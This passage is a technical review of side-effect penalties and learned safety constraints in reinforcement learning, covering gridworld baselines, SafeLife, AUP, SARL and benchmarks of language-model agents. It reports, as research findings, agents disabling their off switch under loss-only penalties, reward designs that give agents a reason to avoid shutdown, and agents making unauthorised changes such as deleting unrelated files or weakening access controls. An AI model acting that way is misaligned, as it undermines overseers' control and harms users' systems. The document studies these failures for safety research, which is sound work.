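Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | How it can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at the start of the episode | It prevents changes that other people make |
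| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing all episode | It undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing on its last step | It ignores delayed harm and doesn't clean up |

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state may take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The inaction baseline avoids this because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

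In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The inaction baseline is the outcome if the agent does nothing, which here is a broken vase, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. To avoid the penalty, the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

The stepwise baseline counts each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks three steps later, the penalty doesn't include the damage, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing on its latest step. To fix this, the designer can simulate the future from both the state after the agent's action and the state that would have followed from doing nothing, with the agent inactive in both simulations, and compare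 what happens.

This remedy still fails in an example from the 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The simulation predicts the broken vase and penalises the agent for opening the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues had favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode.

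Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans consider neither baseline satisfactory. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to close the door but also to put the vase back on the belt, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. The 2020 paper proposes rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete. Lindner et al. object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that the continuing reward may outweigh new side effects.

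Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. If side effects are measured against that outcome, the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Designers could use a better default, such as following the road, but then they have to specify one for each kind of task.

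### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest measure of deviation asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It equals 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

R(x;s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

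Suppose the only things that can change in a warehouse are ten crates, each either intact or burnt. There are 1,024 possible states, all reachable at the start. Once a crate burns, the half of the states in which it is intact can no longer be reached, so the deviation is 0.5. After three fires it is 0.875. The measure distinguishes small accidents from large ones, but it levels off quickly. Burning the other seven crates would add only 0.124, so a penalty based on this measure would do little to deter a robot that has burned three crates from burning the rest.

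Relative reachability is also impractical outside small worlds because it requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. Even these ten crates give more than a million pairs of states.

The future-tasks method from the 2020 paper rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. To discourage the agent from taking the sushi, the method counts only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In worlds without randomness, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An exact version avoided every side effect in three test worlds but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an ordinary agent.

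### SafeLife and the rule about its test measure

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test with generated levels. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Disturbing one cell can therefore change a pattern far away.

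The agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. It must either build patterns in marked squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. Fragile green patterns are often in the way. The reward ignores them, so they represent the hazards that a designer forgot. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, SafeLife runs the level for another 1,000 steps after the episode and records how often each square contains a green cell. It does the same for a copy of the level in which the agent did nothing. The score is the amount of rearrangement needed to turn one record into the other. Averaging over many steps keeps the natural movement of a pattern from counting as damage.

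Wainwright and Eckersley allow this measure only in testing. A training penalty must not treat any cell colour specially, so an agent can't simply learn that green cells matter. Safety Gym, in contrast, trains and tests agents with the same cost, so an agent that does well has obeyed a listed rule. To do well in SafeLife, an agent must avoid damage that its training signal didn't specify.

Their first attempt penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. When the task was to remove red cells in levels without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 cut green side effects from 0.27 to 0.19 on a normalised scale, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 0.76 to 0.70. In levels with spawners, a weight of 0.5 raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. In levels where the agent only had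 to reach the exit, even a weight of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied it to SafeLife. The agent's reward becomes

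$$r(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here r is the task reward, and N is the number of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s,a) is the most reward the agent could still earn under goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing, which serves as a stepwise baseline. The designer sets λ, which here is a weight rather than a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. If there is one auxiliary goal, and the agent could earn 30 under it after doing nothing but 27 after pushing a crate, the penalty for the push is 3λ.

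Reversible actions incur small penalties. If the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.97, a change that takes five steps to undo alters a goal's value by at most 4.7, out of a maximum of 33.3.

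Most of the experiments used a single auxiliary goal, and it had no particular meaning:

1. An agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while a network learns to compress each image of the game into one number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. A second network spends a million steps learning how much of it the agent can obtain from each situation.
3. The second network stops learning. A new agent then trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

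AUP derives its auxiliary goal from images, so it doesn't need the simulator to keep a list of objects. It could in principle work in a world like Genie 4, which has no such list for a written cost to use. However, these experiments used SafeLife, a far simpler world, and the agent itself still received the game's internal state.

### Results on four SafeLife tasks

The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

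| Task | Reward under AUP | Side effects under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% of the ordinary agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |

The results with spawners are impressive because those levels change by themselves, and agents penalised for every changed cell usually earned no reward in them. The first row is weaker evidence, since Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on that task. In the two middle rows, penalising every changed cell prevented more damage than AUP did, but agents trained this way earned less reward.

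AUP's higher reward on two of the tasks is unexpected, since the method adds a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards useful behaviour. They were surprised that one meaningless goal was enough, and that four or eight goals worked less well. They hypothesise that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many goals at once, so measuring almost any of them would reveal the damage.

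In these experiments, each agent trained and was tested on the same eight generated levels. Turner and colleagues also tried 16 levels, 32 levels, and a new level for every episode, all on the easiest task. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. AUP still caused fewer side effects than the ordinary agent at every setting, but its reward also fell when the auxiliary goal was a single number. The researchers suspect that one number can't summarise so many different levels. With a 16-number summary, AUP showed potential to reduce side effects without losing reward, even when every level was new.

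This trend is a problem for open-ended training, where each episode normally uses a new level. The 39% figure comes from a curriculum of eight levels that the agent saw repeatedly.

The other warning concerns the penalty weight, λ. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. Standing still never incurs a penalty under AUP because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Replacing the weight with a budget wouldn't remove this difficulty, because an agent that never moves stays within any budget but discovers nothing.

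### Reusing a safety agent on other tasks

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, asked whether an agent could learn caution once and apply it to several tasks. SARL trains two agents. The safety agent plays its own SafeLife levels and learns only from a side-effect signal that the game provides at every step. The task agent learns its task in the usual way, with an extra term in the loss that training minimises:

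$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\beta\,D(\pi_\theta,\pi_\psi).$$

L is the ordinary loss, and D is the distance between the probabilities that the task agent π_θ and the safety agent π_ψ give to each action. The task agent can still choose differently from the safety agent, but only when doing so earns enough reward to justify it.

The safety agent receives no information about the task, so Miret and colleagues could train it on one task and reuse it on another without further training. They trained one safety agent in static levels where the task was to remove cells, then used it to guide an agent that built patterns in levels with spawners. They also tried the reverse, training a safety agent on building tasks in static levels and reusing it for removing cells in levels with spawners.

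The agents were tested on 100 levels outside the training set. The reused safety agents generally did about as well as ones trained from scratch, though they were somewhat worse at building patterns among spawners. All the SARL agents learned to remove cells among spawners, while the agent trained with side effects subtracted from its reward did little damage but failed at the task.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei had conjectured that learned costs would carry over between tasks, and SARL's results are some of the best evidence for this. But SARL's safety agent received a measurement from SafeLife at every step of how much it was disturbing the level. SARL therefore shows that caution can carry over to a new task once side effects can be measured, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them.

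The test is also not fully independent, because the published scores come from agents selected on the test levels. Every 100,000 steps, Miret and colleagues ran the current agent on the 100 test levels and kept the version that finished them fastest. They also reported the settings they judged the best compromise between the task and safety. The safety agent may have passed on a general tendency not to act, rather than an understanding of side effects. An agent trained only to avoid disturbance gains little by acting, and a tendency not to act would also carry over between tasks.

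### Research since 2024

Later work has kept the baselines and measures from 2018 to 2020 but often uses human input again. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only changes for the worse. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) asks people questions to learn which side effects to avoid, and reports good results in four simulated domains. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses harm that agents cause jointly, such as two robots each blocking half of a corridor. A supervising program divides the penalty among the agents, but the penalty comes from a designer or from human feedback.

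Another approach is to undo mistakes. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds an estimate of reversibility and a rollback step to a standard learning algorithm. In two small environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% and increased reward by 55–66%. Most of the improvement came from rollback, so the method is limited to environments where an earlier state can be restored. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this method and several others, including a Lagrangian one, in worlds where mistakes became steadily harder to reverse. All of them increasingly got stuck in irreversible traps, while agents that could restart each episode kept learning normally. A generator can restart its levels during training, so the result matters mainly for what the agent does afterwards.

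*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations, not in training. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent finishes its task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured something similar in 11 models, all older than today's best, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of permitted changes, and any other change counts as a side effect. For example, if an agent has permission to cancel one meeting, cancelling the whole series is a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 5.5% for the best model and 25.9% for the worst. This definition also needs a list,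 but a list of what the task requires is much shorter than one of everything that could go wrong. A generator that writes new tasks could write the permitted changes along with them.

Penalising language-model agents also involves the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents working in shared code do each other favours that can break an absent team's work. An explicit penalty for harmful favours reduced the harm partly by reducing cooperation. An automatic check that showed agents which code had broken the tests worked better, cutting harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7% while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. Agents that can understand an explanation of the damage may not need as strong a penalty.

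### Good changes that cannot be undone

Many useful acts are irreversible. The standard example is making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If a penalty for side effects forbids breaking the eggs, it also prevents the agent from making the omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues answered in 2018 that the penalty only has to be weighed against the reward. A moderate penalty outweighs the few steps an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They therefore preferred a penalty to a strict constraint. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette however large its reward. A CMDP with a budget above zero is less rigid, but a budget of three broken eggs would still forbid a larger omelette.

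The penalty also has to be graded. Once an agent has broken an egg, it can't restore the starting state, so an all-or-nothing penalty gives it no reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen as well. The 2020 paper tested this in puzzles where collecting coins was irreversible. Agents with an all-or-nothing reward for reversibility pushed boxes into positions from which the boxes couldn't be recovered, as ordinary agents did. Agents with the exact future-tasks reward went around the boxes.

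These replies work for irreversible acts that the task requires, but not for good changes outside the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans imagine an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, which a general penalty would discourage. They also describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The plant's controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Making the penalty larger or smaller can't fix this, because it would still depend only on the mass of the waste.

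One response is to penalise only losses, as relative reachability does, so that the agent is free to improve things. But in a 2018 test, agents with loss-only penalties and an inaction baseline disabled their off switch, while agents whose penalties also counted gains left it alone. Staying switched on increases what an agent can do, and a loss-only penalty doesn't count gains.

Another response is to give more weight to the goals that people care about, but then the designer has to list those goals. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make a more promising suggestion, which is to ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. In a generated environment, the penalty could be used to select the most disruptive episodes for an evaluator to label for a cost model. RLSF already selects episodes that contain unfamiliar states, but an unfamiliar state can be harmless. Selecting for disruption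 might find more unlisted harms with the same number of labels.

### The penalty and the burning crate

One warehouse policy clears 10 crates and burns three, and another clears 8 and brushes against a vase. The written cost ranks the first policy higher. Relative reachability reverses the ranking, without a rule about heaters or fire, if the penalty weight β is large enough. Touching the vase adds no penalty because the vase is still intact, while the three fires add a penalty of 0.875β. The first policy earns 2 more in reward, so the second ranks higher when β is above about 2.3.

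This calculation assumes that the robot can pull crates as well as push them. If it can only push, it can never get a crate away from the wall, so the penalty applies even in levels without heaters. The same penalty that leads the robot to avoid fires in one level would then lead it to avoid a good storage place in another.

The baseline also matters. Suppose a crate catches fire ten steps after the robot pushes it against a heater. Nothing is burning at the time of the push, and when the fire starts, it would start even if the robot did nothing on that step. A stepwise baseline without a simulation of the future therefore does not penalise the fire, just as it does not penalise breaking the vase on the conveyor belt. With a simulation, the robot incurs the penalty when it pushes the crate, but it then has no reason to pull the crate away before it burns. Under AUP, pulling it away can incur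 a second penalty, since saving the crate also changes what the robot can achieve.

A further weakness of AUP is that it can penalise the push only if its auxiliary network has learned that crates burn, and the network stops learning before the agent starts its task. If no crate touched a heater during that earlier phase, or if the generator introduces heaters only later, nothing in its training would lead the network to predict a loss. Retraining the network as new objects arrive might fix this, but Turner and colleagues didn't test it.

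Even a perfect measure of side effects misses the two harms that written rules about outcomes missed. If the simulated heater gives off no heat, the crate stays intact and there is nothing to penalise. A robot that parks a crate in front of a fire exit can always move it away, so it keeps almost all of its options and the penalty is close to zero.

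## Do learned constraints survive a change in how the world works?

A cost of 1 for hitting a wall is correct both on ice and on a dry floor. But a person driving on ice brakes sooner, so a constraint inferred from their driving will reflect the ice as well as the wall. This is a problem for training in generated environments, because Kim and colleagues' method assumes fixed dynamics, while a generator can change the friction, the robot's speed or its body from one level to the next.

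The evidence seems to conflict. Several groups have learned a constraint with one robot or object and used it successfully with another. A theoretical result from 2025 implies that this shouldn't work in general, because what the algorithms learn depends on how the robot moves.

### Failure and the point of no return

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The failure set contains the states where the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states plus every state from which the driver can no longer avoid the harm, such as a car two metres from the tree at full speed. The failure set depends only on where the tree is, but the tube also depends on the car's brakes and steering. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time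 Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, makes the same distinction, noting that a robot can satisfy its constraint now and still be certain to break it later.

Demonstrations of safe driving can't show whether a driver is avoiding only the trees or the whole tube. A driver who avoids only the trees also stays out of the tube, since entering it would end in a collision, and a driver who avoids the tube never hits a tree, since the trees are inside it. Both drivers therefore have exactly the same best routes.

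Qadri and colleagues then prove that, under idealised conditions, constraint inference picks the tube. The algorithm trains a policy without any constraint and looks for the cost function that best separates its states from the expert's. That function is

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{0}(s)}{\rho_{E}(s)},$$

where ρ₀(s) and ρ_E(s) are how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit state s. The unconstrained policy goes everywhere, at least occasionally, while the expert never enters the tube. The ratio is therefore infinite throughout the tube and finite everywhere else.

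The proof assumes an exact solver and an expert who behaves randomly enough to visit every safe state. Real demonstrators don't visit them all, although recordings of many tasks come closer. Any safe state missing from every recording is also forbidden, just as a single-task demonstration rules out harmless warehouse aisles. The proof also assumes worst-case disturbances, such as wind. A driver who meets only light gusts might pass safely through part of the tube, and the learned constraint would then be smaller.

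### A robot that learns its own braking distance

Suppose a warehouse robot drives straight at a wall. If its speed is v and its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second, it stops within

$$x_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At v = 2 and a = 2, the stopping distance is 1 metre. The recordings never show the robot closer than 1 metre at that speed, so the algorithm learns to forbid getting any closer. The generator then produces an icy level, where braking gives only a = 0.5 and the robot needs 4 metres to stop.

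The outcome on ice depends on how the designer uses the constraint. If the constraint simply triggers the brakes, the robot starts braking 1 metre from the wall and hits it at about 1.7 metres per second. If the designer instead trains a new policy on the ice, with the learned constraint as the cost and a budget of zero, the robot learns by trial and error that it must brake earlier to stay out of the forbidden states. It ends up braking at 4 metres, even though the constraint contains no information about ice.

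Qadri and colleagues explain why retraining is safe. The tube includes the failure set under any dynamics, so a policy that stays out of the old tube also avoids failure. A constraint learned on a very agile robot is especially easy to reuse, because a robot that can stop or turn at once has a tube no larger than the failure set.

A constraint learned on a clumsier robot restricts an agile one more than necessary. With brakes of a = 8, the robot could safely travel at 2 metres per second a quarter of a metre from the wall, but the old constraint limits it to 1. If the constraint uses only the robot's position, it forbids the last metre at any speed, and the robot can't fetch a crate that stands against the wall. On ice, the same constraint would make the robot start braking 5 metres from the wall instead of 4. Some tasks become impossible, and then the training problem has no solution.

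A constraint learned on a dry floor can therefore cause crashes on ice if a robot uses it to filter its actions without further training. An agent that retrains with the constraint in each generated level is more likely to lose reward than to crash.

### The test with two cars

Qadri and colleagues checked the theory with a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The car moved forward at a speed of 0.6 by default. The controller could change the agile version's speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so that car could reverse at 0.9. It could change the sluggish version's speed by only 0.7, so that car could barely reverse, and it turned more slowly. Disturbances pushed both cars by up to 0.6 along each axis.

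Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with various starts and goals, ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on each car's data, and calculated the true tubes numerically for comparison. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes. The agile car's constraint nearly matched the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was clearly larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations didn't cover.

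This is good evidence about what the algorithm learns, at least for a car with three state variables. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the researchers didn't train either car with the other's constraint. Their conclusions about transfer come from the mathematical argument.

They also note that earlier research mostly used agile robots, for which the learned constraint looks just like the obstacle. This may be why the constraint Kim and colleagues learned in their ant maze was close to a map of the walls.

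The tube is useful for building safety filters, which override a controller's action when it would lead to danger. A filter has to act before the point of no return, so one based on the failure set alone would act too late. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to build such filters and tests them on four simulated systems, including a car, an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter. The filters did better than those from two earlier methods and about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels. But the method assumes known dynamics, and each filter is for one system. A filter moved to ice without retraining would have the same fault as the robot that brakes at 1 metre.

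### Moving a constraint from one robot to two others

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that learned constraints transfer. It extends Scobee and Sastry's method, which worked only with a list of discrete states, by training a neural network to recognise forbidden states and actions. An extra term in the training objective pushes the network to forbid as little as possible.

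Their demonstrator was a simulated four-legged ant that earned reward for getting away from its starting point. Walking backwards was easier, but the rules forbade going more than 3 units in that direction. After the network had learned this limit, the researchers used it to train the same ant with two legs disabled and a simple point robot with a different task, moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10.

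Averaged over five runs, both robots performed as well as an expert that knew the rule. Two other methods also transferred without violations, but their robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule, even though a violation ended the episode. The constraints those two methods learned were so restrictive that the robots could hardly do their tasks. All three methods would have scored the same on a transfer test that counted only violations.

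The constraint did transfer, but under favourable conditions. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint on the ant's x and y position alone, because the rest of the ant's observations, such as its joint angles, did not apply to a robot without legs. This also removed speed, without which a network cannot learn a braking distance that depends on it. Other successful transfers had a similar advantage. Chirra and colleagues left out the robot's own speed before moving a cost to Doggo, and the AutoCost network took only lidar as input.

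The ant with two disabled legs kept its full observations but was less agile than the original. Qadri and colleagues expect a constraint to lose little when it is transferred to a less agile robot, provided the original robot can stop quickly. Both new robots also used newly trained policies. The experiment therefore fits the theory. A harder test would be to learn the constraint from a heavy robot that takes several metres to stop, apply it to a nimble one, and measure the lost reward.

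### Removing the task from the constraint

Dynamics are not the only thing that can leak into a learned constraint. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, argue that constraints often fail in new settings because they still contain part of the original task. Their method first infers one overall reward r that explains the demonstrations, then splits it:

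$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + r_{\text{constraint}}(s,a).$$

The designer chooses which features the task reward may use, such as the positions of a tray and its goal. Using only those features, the algorithm finds the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible. The constraint accounts for the remaining behaviour, and a constrained RL algorithm combines this constraint with a new task reward.

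In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues used 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then generated 6,000 test environments with three types of object. Half had starts and goals like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials. With new objects, its success rate was up to 72% higher than that of Anwar and colleagues' method, the next best. It also had the lowest violation rates when following or wiping 100 randomly curved surfaces. A real robot arm that had learned from a bar could carry a T-shaped object.

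This is stronger evidence than the ant experiment because objects of different shapes tip differently, so the dynamics did change. But the rule concerned the object's tilt, which was among the observations. The network could therefore learn something close to the failure itself, and the new policy could learn how each object tips.

The reason Anwar and colleagues' method did so much worse with new objects is less clear. Jang and colleagues attribute this to parts of the task left in the learned constraints, and in a separate test the constraints from the other methods were highly correlated with the task reward. The tube offers another explanation. The tray can't save a bar at certain combinations of tilt and speed. These combinations are specific to the bar, so a constraint that includes them would be wrong for a T-shape. The tray experiment changed the object without measuring the two effects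 separately, so either could account for the drop.

### Conditions for safe transfer

Yue and colleagues, who compared learned constraints with penalties folded into the reward, also worked out when a learned constraint should remain valid. They prove that, with a budget of zero, the learned cost still blocks any action that would earn more reward than the expert's choice in both the old world and the new one. This guarantee doesn't cover actions that become attractive only in the new world. For example, if crates are too heavy to push on a dry floor, the expert recordings can't show that pushing them to the heaters should be avoided. On an icy level, where the crates slide easily, the agent may have a reason to push them there and no learned constraint to prevent it.

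With a budget above zero, even the overlap isn't safe. Yue and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out discounting. The budget is 0.8, and entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1. The algorithm learns a cost of 0.85. This error is harmless in the original world, because 0.85 also exceeds the budget and rules out the cell, so the demonstrations can't reveal it. In the new world, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, which lowers the expected cost to 0.765 under the learned function and 0.9 under the true one. The agent takes the route because the learned cost is now within the budget, even though the true cost still exceeds it.

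Yue and colleagues changed the reward much more than the dynamics in their experiments. In the grid worlds where penalties failed and explicit constraints held, the share of random moves rose only from 5% to 10%. In the test with a simulated running robot, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the observations, but did not change the physics. An agent in a grid also has no momentum, so it has almost no braking distance to learn. These results are convincing evidence about changes in reward but weak evidence about changes in dynamics, such as ice.

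Yue and colleagues also bound the error that a transferred cost can cause when the true constraint is the same in both worlds. The bound in their proof is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(d\,\sin\theta + \sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma}\Big)^2.$$

Here ε limits how far the best policy under the true cost can fall short of the optimum when scored with the learned cost. A large shortfall means the learned cost penalises good behaviour too heavily. The distance d is the error in the learned cost, θ is an angle measuring how much the two worlds' dynamics differ, and ε₁ is the shortfall under the old dynamics with the new reward. The constants σ and η depend on the problem. The bound requires every policy to visit each permitted state with some minimum probability.

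The formula makes sense qualitatively, because it allows a bigger change in dynamics when the learned cost is more accurate. But a designer can't use it to work out how much ice is acceptable. The constant σ contains the factor exp(−2R/(α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward after subtracting costs, α is the weight on random exploration, and γ is the discount factor. With R = α = 1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is e⁻²⁰⁰, so the bound is useless unless ε₁ is almost exactly zero.

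### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of constraint inference, where the safety constraints are known and the expert's reward is not. Their main theorem is that a learned reward will work under all small changes in dynamics and any change in the constraint limits only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant.

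A learned reward may not transfer to a new world because it can contain terms that cancel out only in the original one. Suppose pushing a lever has a 50% chance of sending a robot into a side room. A learned reward might include a penalty of 5 for pushing the lever and a bonus of 10 for arriving in the room. On average these cancel, so they don't affect the robot's behaviour and demonstrations can't rule them out. If the lever works every time in a new level, the robot gains 5 from each push, which gives it an incentive to push the lever that the experts didn't have.

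Constraints also make the expert's reward ambiguous. If a limit already stops the expert from taking an action more often, a higher reward for that action would produce the same recordings. An error in the learned reward for that action would therefore appear only when someone relaxes the limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that demonstrations from a single world can't resolve these ambiguities if the reward can be any function. Restricting the reward to a suitable set of features can resolve them. In an experiment on a 36-cell grid, they relaxed the safety limits after learning. When the algorithm could place rewards only on the 20 edge cells, the resulting policy was optimal to within rounding error. When it could use all 36 cells, the policy fell short of optimal by 0.0017. Methods that ignored the constraints during learning fell short by 0.29 and 0.59. The experiment didn't change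 the dynamics, so only the proof supports the claim about new dynamics.

The theorem is about rewards, but costs have the same problem, because Yue and colleagues' description of all the cost functions that fit a set of demonstrations contains the same kind of cancelling term. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also starts from the fact that rewards which explain the same behaviour can lead to different policies in other settings. Restricting the features helped in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid, the ant experiment and the tray experiment, but in each case somebody had to know which features mattered.

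### Learning the hazard and the physics separately

Demonstrations in several worlds could replace some of that knowledge. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards transfer if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. Its algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics, then requests demonstrations wherever they would most reduce its uncertainty. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and the transfer guarantee holds for any new dynamics. A generator suits this method because it can produce the required dynamics on demand. However, nobody has yet shown the same results for constraints.

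Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each set of dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the braking example, the constraints require distances of 4, 1 and 0.25 metres from the wall at the same speed, so the combined constraint requires 0.25 metres. Adding robots with better brakes moves its boundary closer to the wall. In each new level, the designer can use this estimate of the failure set as the cost and let training find the braking distance. If training needs a warning before the collision, the designer can calculate a new tube from the failure set and the level's dynamics.

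This proposal removes unnecessary caution, but the combined constraint misses every failure state that any of the learned constraints misses. If each of ten constraints misses a different 1% of the failure states, the combined constraint misses 10%. Hazards that exist in only some worlds are another problem. If heaters are hot in half of the levels and cold in the rest, competent workers will leave crates against the cold ones, and the combined constraint will permit this everywhere. That is correct if the observations show whether a crate is burning, since the fire is the failure and touching a hot heater only leads to it. If the observations don't show fire, the combined constraint no longer covers the hazard.

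An experiment could settle most of the dispute by using a generator to vary friction, brakes and bodies while keeping the hazards the same. Researchers would learn constraints from robots with stopping distances between 0.5 and 2 metres, then test them at 0.25 and 4 metres and on bodies absent from the demonstrations. They would compare a constraint learned from one world, the combined constraint, and the true written cost, using each both to train a new policy and to filter an old one. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints that involve the order of events, already uses part of this design. Its evaluation transfers each learned constraint to new randomly generated environments and trains a new policy in each.

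The test would have to measure reward as well as collisions, since a constraint that forbids everything also prevents crashes. If a policy using the constraint from one world earned as much reward as one using the true cost at 0.25 metres, the concern about dynamics would be exaggerated. If it were safe but earned much less, and using the combined constraint made up the difference, that would support learning the failure states separately. Computing time has limited such tests. Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 tasks because the algorithm trains a policy for each one. Simulators as fast as CRAX should make a much larger test feasible.

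## How large should the cost budget be, and which levels should be trained on?

Even a cost function that is correct in every level needs a budget, and a single budget rarely suits every level a generator can build. A budget of 25 may be easy to meet in an empty warehouse and impossible in a crowded one. The budget also affects which levels to train on, because a curriculum based on regret requires an estimate of how well an agent could do in a level without exceeding the budget.

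### What an average over levels hides

The CMDP averages cost over episodes. With many levels, the usual extension averages over levels too. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\varphi}\big[J_r^\theta(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\varphi}\big[J_c^\theta(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

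Here φ is the mix of levels the agent should learn to handle, and J_r^θ and J_c^θ are its expected reward and cost in level θ.

Suppose the mix contains three equally common warehouses, and the agent's costs in them are 0, 0 and 60. The average is 20, so the agent meets a budget of 25, even though its cost in the third warehouse is more than twice that. The Lagrangian method encourages this pattern because it penalizes cost at the same rate λ in every level, so the agent learns to incur cost in the levels where doing so gains the most reward. This is sensible if the cost measures wear on the robot's tyres, since the owner pays for the total, but it is much harder to defend if the cost measures injuries.

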